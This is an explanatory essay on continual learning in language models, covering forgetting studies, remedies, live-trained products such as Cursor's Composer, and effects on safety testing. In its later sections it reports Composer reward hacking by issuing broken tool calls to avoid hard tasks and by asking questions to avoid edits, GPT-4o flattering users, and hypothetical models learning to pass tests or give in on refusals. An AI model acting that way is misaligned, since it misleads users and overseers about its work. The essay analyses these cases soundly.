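
Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model trained on it. With *K* tasks, it is

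[1 / (*K* − 1)] × Σ [*R*(*K*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*)], for *j* from 1 to *K* − 1

The recipe score fell from 80 to 50 and the shopping list score from 75 to 65, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20 points, where a negative figure means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures how far earlier training has improved a task before the model trains on it:

[1 / (*K* − 1)] × Σ [*R*(*j* − 1, *j*) − *R*(0, *j*)], for *j* from 2 to *K*

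Before training on each task began, scores had risen from 30 to 36 on shopping lists and from 20 to 24 on puzzles, so forward transfer is (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 points.

This assistant forgets a lot and still improves overall, so forgetting alone doesn't refute the premise. But its average score rises by 15 points in the first stage, 11 in the second and only 2 in the third. If this trend continues, the average could start to fall within a few more stages. Backward transfer isn't enough to judge by on its own either, since a model that never learns anything scores 0, which indicates no forgetting.

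### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of accumulation, adding one fact at a time. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C, and taught them to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the model's weights before starting on the next.

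They compared two kinds of training text. One repeated the same sentence in two formats. The other had 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, drew out a consequence or contrasted it with common knowledge. The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself and others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It wouldn't, because the cold would melt it.)

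Right after learning a fact from the repeated sentence, the model often recited it without answering the question. It scored 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer that included the fact than when they required the correct conclusion. When it learned from varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

After training the models on all twenty facts, the researchers retested them on the first nineteen under the strict standard. The model trained on repeated sentences answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, and the one trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

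The varied examples may simply have taught each fact more thoroughly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the kind of text for the first fact independently of the kind for the other ten. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table gives the accuracy on the first fact after training on all eleven.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated sentences | Ten later facts from varied examples |
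|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Using varied text for the later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points (95 percent interval 29 to 46), possibly because training on one repeated sentence teaches a model to give that sentence in reply to almost anything. The wrong answers in the twenty-fact experiment fit this explanation. For facts on which the model trained on repeated sentences now failed every question, 69 percent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. But the repeated sentences also changed the weights more in total, and larger changes cause more forgetting, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

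The model had not completely lost those facts. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability it gave to a plain statement of each one. Among the facts it could no longer use at all, a median of 69 percent of the rise in log-probability from training remained. Suppose the typical probability of each word in the Zorvathine sentence was 1.8 percent before training and 37 percent just after it. In natural logarithms, that is a rise from −4 to −1. If 69 percent of the rise remains, the logarithm is −1.93 and the probability is still about 15 percent, even though a question about Zorvathine now brings up some other fact. The researchers describe this as lost access rather than erasure, but they didn't show that anyone could recover the answers.

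Even the more successful method damaged the model's general ability. After the model was trained on twenty facts using varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated items, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. The model was also much better at using a fact when it was in the prompt. On questions that required using a fact, the trained model was right 46 percent of the time from its weights alone and 77 percent when the researchers also put the fact in the prompt.

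The facts mostly contradicted what the model had already learned, which probably made them harder to learn than ordinary news. The main experiments also used a small model and a fairly aggressive way of teaching single facts.

### Eight methods and four copies of Wikipedia

Existing facts on the web change and new ones appear, so a system that learns from the web has to overwrite some old knowledge and keep the rest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight methods on this problem and others, all with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Two methods rewrote instructions or notes without changing the model's weights. Four trained all the weights, either on prepared answers or by reinforcement learning. The last two were Cartridges, the small trained cache described earlier, and a method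 that adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The study first trained the model on three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 examples for each: choosing the right software tool for a request, answering questions about company finances, and answering questions about biology. A method called GEPA, which automatically rewrites the model's standing instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the weights are frozen, if new instructions displace old ones. Part of the loss may have come from formatting, because each task required its own answer format and an answer in the wrong format scored zero.

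Only one method, a version of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Self-distillation trains the model on the new task while keeping its predictions close to those of the earlier model.

The test closest to reading the live web used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025, 1 December, 1 January and 1 February. The researchers extracted facts that had changed from each copy to the next, such as which city São Paulo was twinned with, and trained the model on 500 of them each time. After each round they tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. They counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the expected answer.

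Self-distillation, the most successful method on the three tasks, did badly here. Its accuracy on unchanged facts fell from about 30 percent after the first round to 15 percent after the third. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 18 percent after the first round and 24 percent after the third, but its accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26 percent. GEPA chose its instructions by their scores on changed facts from the validation set, which may have inflated its result. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the best method that trained weights. It averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts without the same loss of accuracy on unchanged facts.

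An appendix to the study reports quite different results from a cleaner version of the test. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were only new formatting, reordered lists or other edits with no new fact to learn. The researchers kept only types of fact that have a single checkable answer, used a language model to discard trivial edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Self-distillation then no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO scored about 0.22 out of 1 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and its score on unchanged facts stayed flat. Another method, SDPO, also reached 0.22 on the changed facts.

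Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore have come from poor training examples or crude scoring. The researchers changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The gains in the cleaner version are small and come from a single run, so they could be chance. If the test facts were not among the 500 in training, as the split suggests, low scores are unsurprising, because a model can't learn one city's twin from being told another's.

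But the result is discouraging for someone who wants a kitchen assistant to keep up with the news. Three rounds of training on edits to Wikipedia, a carefully maintained source, produced at best a small improvement, and only after someone filtered the edits. No method did well throughout. GRPO, the strongest on Wikipedia, got worse when the task was to predict share prices from company filings, where chance heavily influences which predictions turn out right.

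### What the remedies cost

The bean model shows how several remedies work. In the last three rows below, the developer has already trained the model on dried beans and now wants to train it on tinned beans too, without making it forget what it learned about dried ones.

| Training | *a* | *b* | Dried (should be 60) | Tinned (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dried, then tinned alone | 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
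| Tinned, mixed with old dried examples | 10 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Tinned, with a penalty for moving *a* or *b* | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| *a* and *b* frozen, with an extra weight of −20 for tinned beans | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

Li and colleagues used replay in their monthly updates, which means they mixed old examples in with the new text. Replay takes up training time that could go to new text, and it requires keeping the old examples. A company that builds on another firm's open-weight model usually doesn't have the model's original training data.

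Keeping old data can also be impractical in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses maintenance data from Bosch, whose machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Across 25 product configurations introduced over five years, continual learning methods predicted maintenance needs better than ordinary fine-tuning, separate models for each configuration and other alternatives, and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent. The methods succeeded at accumulating knowledge, but on one well-defined job where new data arrives in clear batches.

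The penalty in the table is a simple case of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. IBM describes it as slowing down changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Training minimises

error on the new task + (*λ* / 2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

where *θ*ᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the bean example the old task depends equally on both weights. With a penalty as strong as the error itself, *a* stops halfway between 30 and 10, and both estimates end up 10 minutes out. A stronger penalty would protect dried beans better and leave tinned beans worse. The method never finds *b* = 50, because it protects each weight separately and does not let one make up for a change in the other.

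O'Neill and colleagues tried a related protection that penalises each new adapter for acting on the same parts of the input as earlier ones. The penalty cut the overlap between adapters by more than half, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, a difference too small to show a benefit. The overlap was tiny even without the penalty, so it was probably not the main cause of forgetting.

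Adding small, separate sets of weights, such as adapters, avoids damage to the original model, as in the last row of the table. But the software then has to recognise which set a request needs, and each set can hold only so much. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small corrections but could hardly turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Merging adapters into the model brings back the risk of damage. Both the 1 percent and the 46 percent in the twenty-fact experiment came from merged adapters. In the Berkeley study, Cartridges kept its trained part separate and preserved unchanged Wikipedia facts better than most methods, but on changed facts it scored 0.8 points below the untrained model on average. Some newer methods update the model itself but change only a few memory slots that the new text uses. Because they also leave most weights alone, they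 carry the same risk of learning too little.

Self-distillation limits change in the model's answers and lets the weights move as they need to. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles:

1. As the "teacher", the model sees a question together with an expert's example answer.
2. As the "student", it sees only the question and writes its own answer.
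3. Training shifts the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's answer.

For an answer *y* to question *x*, with example *c*, the basic method minimises the average of

ln [p(*y* | *x*) / p(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

over answers that the student writes. If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the result is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes that answer less likely. The probabilities match when the student has absorbed what the example added to the context.

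This depends on the model being able to learn from an example in its context. In one test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42 percent of tasks unaided and all of them when given a suitable example. Its predictions as a teacher also stayed closer to the original model's (a divergence of 0.68) than those of a model trained to copy the experts' answers (1.26). Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn with no loss on the earlier ones, whereas a model trained to copy the answers lost each skill once it moved on to the next.

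*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempts, and reported that it balanced learning programming against forgetting better than GRPO did. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Denser ≠ Better*, which compared the two methods over a series of four subjects: mathematics, science, tool use and programming. SDPO raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7 to 56.4 percent after the first stage, but the score had fallen to 34.4 percent by the end. Its final tool-use score was 9.9 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for the original model. In a version where the teacher's weights followed the student's more closely, the model collapsed after the third subject and its scores stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues think the teacher and student had reinforced each other's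 quirks.

GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The model trained this way learned mathematics more slowly, reaching 44.7 percent after the first stage, but it finished above the original model in every category. This is good evidence that skills can accumulate in the weights over several rounds of training. However, GRPO needs results that can be checked, and few requests to a kitchen assistant produce them.

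Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, changes the design of the network. Some layers update quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and hold more stable knowledge. Google built a test model called Hope this way. According to IBM, Hope predicted text more accurately and did better on common-sense questions than a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

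Hope had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the roboticist Chris Paxton said it still seemed far from use on anything more than toy tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data and carefully manage which parts of the model update, and that it is hard to tell which learning system caused a mistake when several run at once. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

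### Will someone solve it soon?

In June, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* and argued that it would take more than a few years to solve. He added in December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. But he thought human-level continual learning could take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it to learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since.

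Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem is a major obstacle. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, reducing forgetting would solve only part of the problem. A model could retain everything it learned and still fail to apply it to a new task, much as Qwen3 could recite a fact about Zorvathine without working out what would happen to the vessel.

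People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", though the evidence isn't described in Transformer's account. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the paper on loss of plasticity, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He points to ideas from a training algorithm called continual backprop. None of the experiments described here tried that algorithm on a language model.

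Others think developers can get most of the benefit without solving the problem in the weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that better notes and better use of long contexts would become quite useful substitutes during 2026 and 2027.

Whether Douglas was right depends partly on what counts as satisfying. If notes count, he has a reasonable case, since agents with frozen weights had learned to handle recurring tasks by July 2026. Published results for learning in the weights fell well short of his forecast. A model trained with GRPO could accumulate four skills when the tasks were checkable, but a model trained with O'Neill and colleagues' best method lost more than half of what it had been taught after twenty facts.

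The leading companies also had not visibly changed how they deliver new models. In early December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197* and was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, both of which are numbered releases. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model to January. Laboratories may have made more progress than they have published, but with less than a month of 2026 left, Patel's more cautious forecast fitted the public evidence better than Douglas's.

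## Products whose models are updated from use

A few products come closer than numbered releases do to the popular idea of AI that keeps learning, because their makers train the models on users' reactions and send the updated weights back to the same users. Google does this slowly with its federated keyboard models. Cursor, a programming-tool company, has done it much faster, replacing one model's weights every couple of hours.

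### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor Tab runs each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next change to the code and can display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles over 400 million requests a day. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning.)

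Wrong suggestions distract people, so a good model also has to suggest nothing at times. In 2022 a rival tool, GitHub Copilot, used a separate small model to filter suggestions. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained the model that makes the suggestions to hold back when appropriate.

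In its simplest form, Cursor's reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing. With a 10 percent chance, the average is −0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. Cursor could raise this threshold to 40 percent by changing the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

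To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇*J*(*θ*) = average of [*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*, *θ*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action in that state, and π is the probability that a model with weights *θ* takes that action. The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the model shows suggestions at 500 similar points in people's code, and programmers accept 50 of them. The acceptances add 37.5 to the total reward and the 450 rejections subtract 112.5, so training makes the model less likely to suggest anything at such points.

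The formula works only if the current weights produced the actions. After an update, the reactions Cursor has collected are to the previous checkpoint's actions, so the company has to deploy the new checkpoint to users and collect again. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and people accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and people would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Fewer rejected suggestions make the product better, but they don't show that the model could solve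 harder programming problems.

Jain mentions no test that each checkpoint had to pass before it reached users. Going without one may be tolerable for a model that only offers suggestions, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

### A new coding model every five hours

Composer, Cursor's other model, edits files and runs commands by itself, so a bad version could do more damage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor began training it on live use as well. Composer's simulated sessions could reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but they were much less accurate about how the programmer would behave.

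Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. The company doesn't say whether a person approves each one. One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, its median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. CursorBench probably resembles customers' work better than those benchmarks do, but it is internal, so outsiders can't check how many problems it catches.

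Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These figures also come from the company itself, which gives no margins of error or numbers of users. If the changes are relative and 80 percent of edits stayed in the code before, about 82 percent would stay afterwards. The largest gain is in speed. An edit can also stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. Even so, more lasting edits and fewer complaints are reasonable signs of better work, so Composer is good evidence that updating a model's weights from live use can make it better at a real job.

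### When training rewards the wrong thing

Because a reward is only a measurement of what the company wants, training can raise it without improving the model's work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happened to Composer at least twice during live training.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid commands. Composer then began producing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

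The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1 (Cursor hasn't published the real values). A task with a 20 percent chance of success then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A discarded example, like one with a reward of 0, doesn't change the weights. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, everything else becomes more likely, including broken commands. In Tab, the option worth 0 was to show nothing, which is what Cursor wanted, but in Composer it was to issue a broken command, which let the model avoid hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

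In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

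Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done. They write that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a fair point, although users have to put up with the bug before they can report it. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. Programming is a favourable case, because the editor records which code people keep. A kitchen assistant has no similar record for recipes, so it would have to rely on weaker signals, such as a thumbs-up.

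### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI used such ratings in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

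Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. A small increase in *w*, such as from 40 to 45 percent, would therefore reverse which answer training favours.

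Unlike Cursor's checkpoints, this update went through a slower review with people involved. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

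The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test failed here because it measured much the same thing as the faulty reward. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well both when trained on their ratings and when tested on whether they like it. Cursor's measure of lasting edits is less vulnerable to this problem, since flattery doesn't make code work, but its count of dissatisfied messages has some of the same weakness.

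### What Tay did and did not learn

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and told users that the more they chatted with it, the smarter it would get. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. People often describe Tay as a chatbot that learned from the internet and turned racist. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who he said had exploited a vulnerability. He did not describe the vulnerability.

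Some of the abuse required no learning. Tay would repeat a phrase when a user told it to, and people used this to make it post whatever they liked. Other offensive posts appeared without that command, and their origin is less clear. Tay may have stored phrases from users and reused them, much like notes in a memory store. Microsoft's software may have retrained part of the system during the day. Or the posts may have drawn on the data Microsoft used to build Tay before the launch, which included filtered public data and material written by its staff, some of them improvisational comedians. Microsoft's apology doesn't establish which explanation is right, so Tay is poor evidence that public use can make a model's weights worse within hours.

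If Tay did learn from its users, it picked up what they said without any reliable measure of whether its replies were good. Composer's training has such a measure, though an imperfect one, and includes tests between collecting people's reactions and releasing the next checkpoint.

### Grok's weekly improvements

Of all the assistants, Grok has the publicity that comes closest to the popular belief. It is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which later took the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Musk announced a public beta of Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The News' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* reported that a "rapid learning" architecture would bring continuous improvements now that the public could use the model, and that Musk had urged people to send feedback. Asianet Newsable wrote that the model "will improve itself every week based on what users say".

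Weekly improvement could mean several things. Software could adjust the weights automatically based on users' reactions, as at Cursor. Staff could read the feedback and train a new checkpoint each week. Or they could leave the weights unchanged and revise the standing instructions and tools.

The company released Beta 2 in early March, about two weeks after the first beta. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction-following, fewer made-up claims, cleaner display of scientific formulas, and more reliable image search and display. The formula and image improvements could come from changes outside the model. Better instruction-following could come from new weights or from rewritten standing instructions. The list doesn't show which, and The News noted that details of the internal changes "were not fully disclosed".

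xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes ordinary pretraining and post-training. Most of the card's test results are for what it calls the "final deployed checkpoint", and it doesn't mention weekly learning. Some of the training data came from real use of the company's products, at least for teaching the model which requests to refuse.

The card also gives a reason to retest after every change. Grok 4.20 followed standing instructions better than earlier versions, which also made it easier to misuse through them. In simulated tasks where such instructions encouraged misuse, it complied 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1. A company that improved instruction-following every week could make this problem worse without noticing unless it also repeated the safety tests.

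Outside developers seem to have received fixed versions. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* offers a model whose name ends in "0309", probably for 9 March. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* for developers have one entry for Grok 4.20, in March, followed by Grok 4.5 in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 in September. These notes don't cover the consumer app, where weekly changes would most likely have appeared, so they can't rule out such changes.

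The strongest written evidence for continuous learning is SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated in August for Grok 4.6. It says the training data was collected no later than June 2026 and that the model is "continuously refined on new data after this date". It doesn't say how often this happens, what the new data is, or whether refined weights reach users under the same version name. The wording resembles Anthropic's remark about constantly updating Claude's data, which turned out to be consistent with a fixed cutoff for each model.

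The rest of the summary describes separate versions. SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by further training a saved checkpoint of Grok 4.5, partly on anonymised records of people's work in Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI owned Cursor by then. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) adds that Grok 4.5 generated example answers for training its successor and that automatic checks removed faulty ones. SpaceXAI could now apply Cursor's five-hour method to Grok, but none of these documents says that it has. There is good evidence that Grok 4.20 was updated frequently, at least in its first weeks, but the claim that its weights learned from users every week remains unproven.

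SpaceXAI also runs a web crawler that looks for public pages and rescans them for updates. The company filters these pages before training on them, so the model doesn't learn from them as they are crawled. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026 for a model released in July.

Cursor's live training depends even less on reading the web. Composer 2 can search the web while it works, but the policy gradient formula treats a page it finds as part of the situation, *s*. Training uses the reward to change the probability of the model's own action, *a*, and reading a page brings no reward by itself. If the page helped Composer write code that the user kept, training would make similar code more likely in similar situations. Other users would get that change only after Cursor had trained, tested and released a new checkpoint.

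## What change after release does to testing and approval

Cursor can test each Composer checkpoint before release because its weights then stay fixed until the next checkpoint. According to the fifth premise, nobody can fully test a system that keeps changing. This is also true of a fixed system, because people can ask it endlessly many things, but the test results at least apply to the system that people go on to use.

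### What a test result covers

Suppose a tester picks 300 food-safety questions at random from those that families ask, and the kitchen assistant gives no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which is about 5 percent at *p* = 0.01 and lower for any higher rate. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

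That limit applies only to the system that gave the 300 answers, because the rate also depends on the weights, the rest of the context and the surrounding software, which may block some answers. If the maker installs new weights, the tester has no answers from the new model, which may be just as safe but needs its own test.

| What changes after the test | Example | What the result still covers |
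|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A phone's own model, used offline without stored notes | The kinds of question tested, for as long as the phone keeps that model |
| The maker tests and installs new weights | Composer | The tested version, until the next release |
| The weights change during use | A model that trains on every conversation | Only the weights as they were during the test |
| Search results, tools or notes change around fixed weights | An assistant with web search and a memory store | Answers given in contexts like those in the test |

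Most of today's assistants have fixed weights and a changing context. Suppose a kitchen assistant passes its tests in January, and in July a page that recommends boiling home-bottled beans for ten minutes reaches the top of the search results. Boiling does not reliably kill botulism spores, which can then produce their toxin in the sealed jar. The assistant could repeat this dangerous advice even though its weights haven't changed since the tests. Testers can put bad pages and misleading notes into the test contexts, but they can't try every page or every household's notes.

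Changes in one AI system can also affect another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes an imaginary hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, monitors patients afterwards and requires stronger warning signs before it raises an alarm for patients with low scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Because the same score now means something different, the second system may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed.

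### Do evaluations expire?

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that test results have a "half-life" for systems whose weights change during use. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. A government institute tests CodeBot before release. Six months later, programmers are using a model with different weights, and the institute's report may no longer describe it.

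This could happen if CodeBot became better at exploiting software vulnerabilities after security researchers discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Whether it does depends on how it is trained. A model that learns to predict its users' messages could pick up what the researchers know. Composer's training makes the model's own successful actions more likely, so a CodeBot trained this way would mainly get better at the tasks users gave it and rewarded.

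CodeBot could also become less willing to refuse. When it turns down a request, some users reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give in. The GPT-4o update is a partial precedent. OpenAI thought that users' ratings had probably made the model more flattering, though that case involved agreeing with people too readily rather than helping with dangerous requests.

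If CodeBot then causes harm, investigators have to work out whether its original training or something it learned later was responsible. Saved checkpoints would make this easier. Suppose the maker has kept 1,000 checkpoints in order, and only the later ones give the harmful answer. Investigators can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. About ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This works only if the behaviour changed once and stayed changed. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, investigators would also have to ask each checkpoint several times. They would learn which update changed the behaviour, but would still have to find out why it did and who is responsible.

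The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns from every interaction would also learn from its tests, so testing it more often might teach it to pass them without making it safer. Testers can avoid much of this problem by testing a copy with learning switched off.

A better reply to the whole argument is that a maker can keep training the model in the background while users stay on a saved version that has passed its tests. Testers then have a fixed model to evaluate again, and the Initiative accepts that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update.

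If outside experts need a week to evaluate a version and the maker releases a new one every five hours, 33 more will have come out before they finish. The maker must then release less often, let outsiders test only some versions, or rely on its own quicker tests, as Cursor does. Release tests also catch only the faults they measure, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

The Initiative offers scenarios rather than data and acknowledges that the leading models do not yet learn continually at scale. Its conclusion holds for a system that sends untested weights to users. The importance of that conclusion depends on how quickly safety behaviour changes when a model trains on ordinary material, which researchers have measured.

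### What harmless training does to refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights as everything else the model learns. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained three open-weight models on three harmless tasks in turn, each with 5,000 examples: completing computer code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, tested the models on 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. The table shows how often the models complied.

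| Model | Before training | After three tasks, average | Range across the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

All 18 sequences left the model less safe than it was at the start. Three rounds of code alone, with fewer examples, also raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so the variety of tasks wasn't necessary for the decline.

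The order of training made a large difference. When Llama trained on science questions first, its rate rose only from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. When that task came last, the final rate averaged 47.7 percent. A maker that tested the science update on the original model and found little harm could therefore badly underestimate the harm from the same update two rounds later. The models also got much better at their new tasks, so a maker that measured only those tasks would have seen steady progress.

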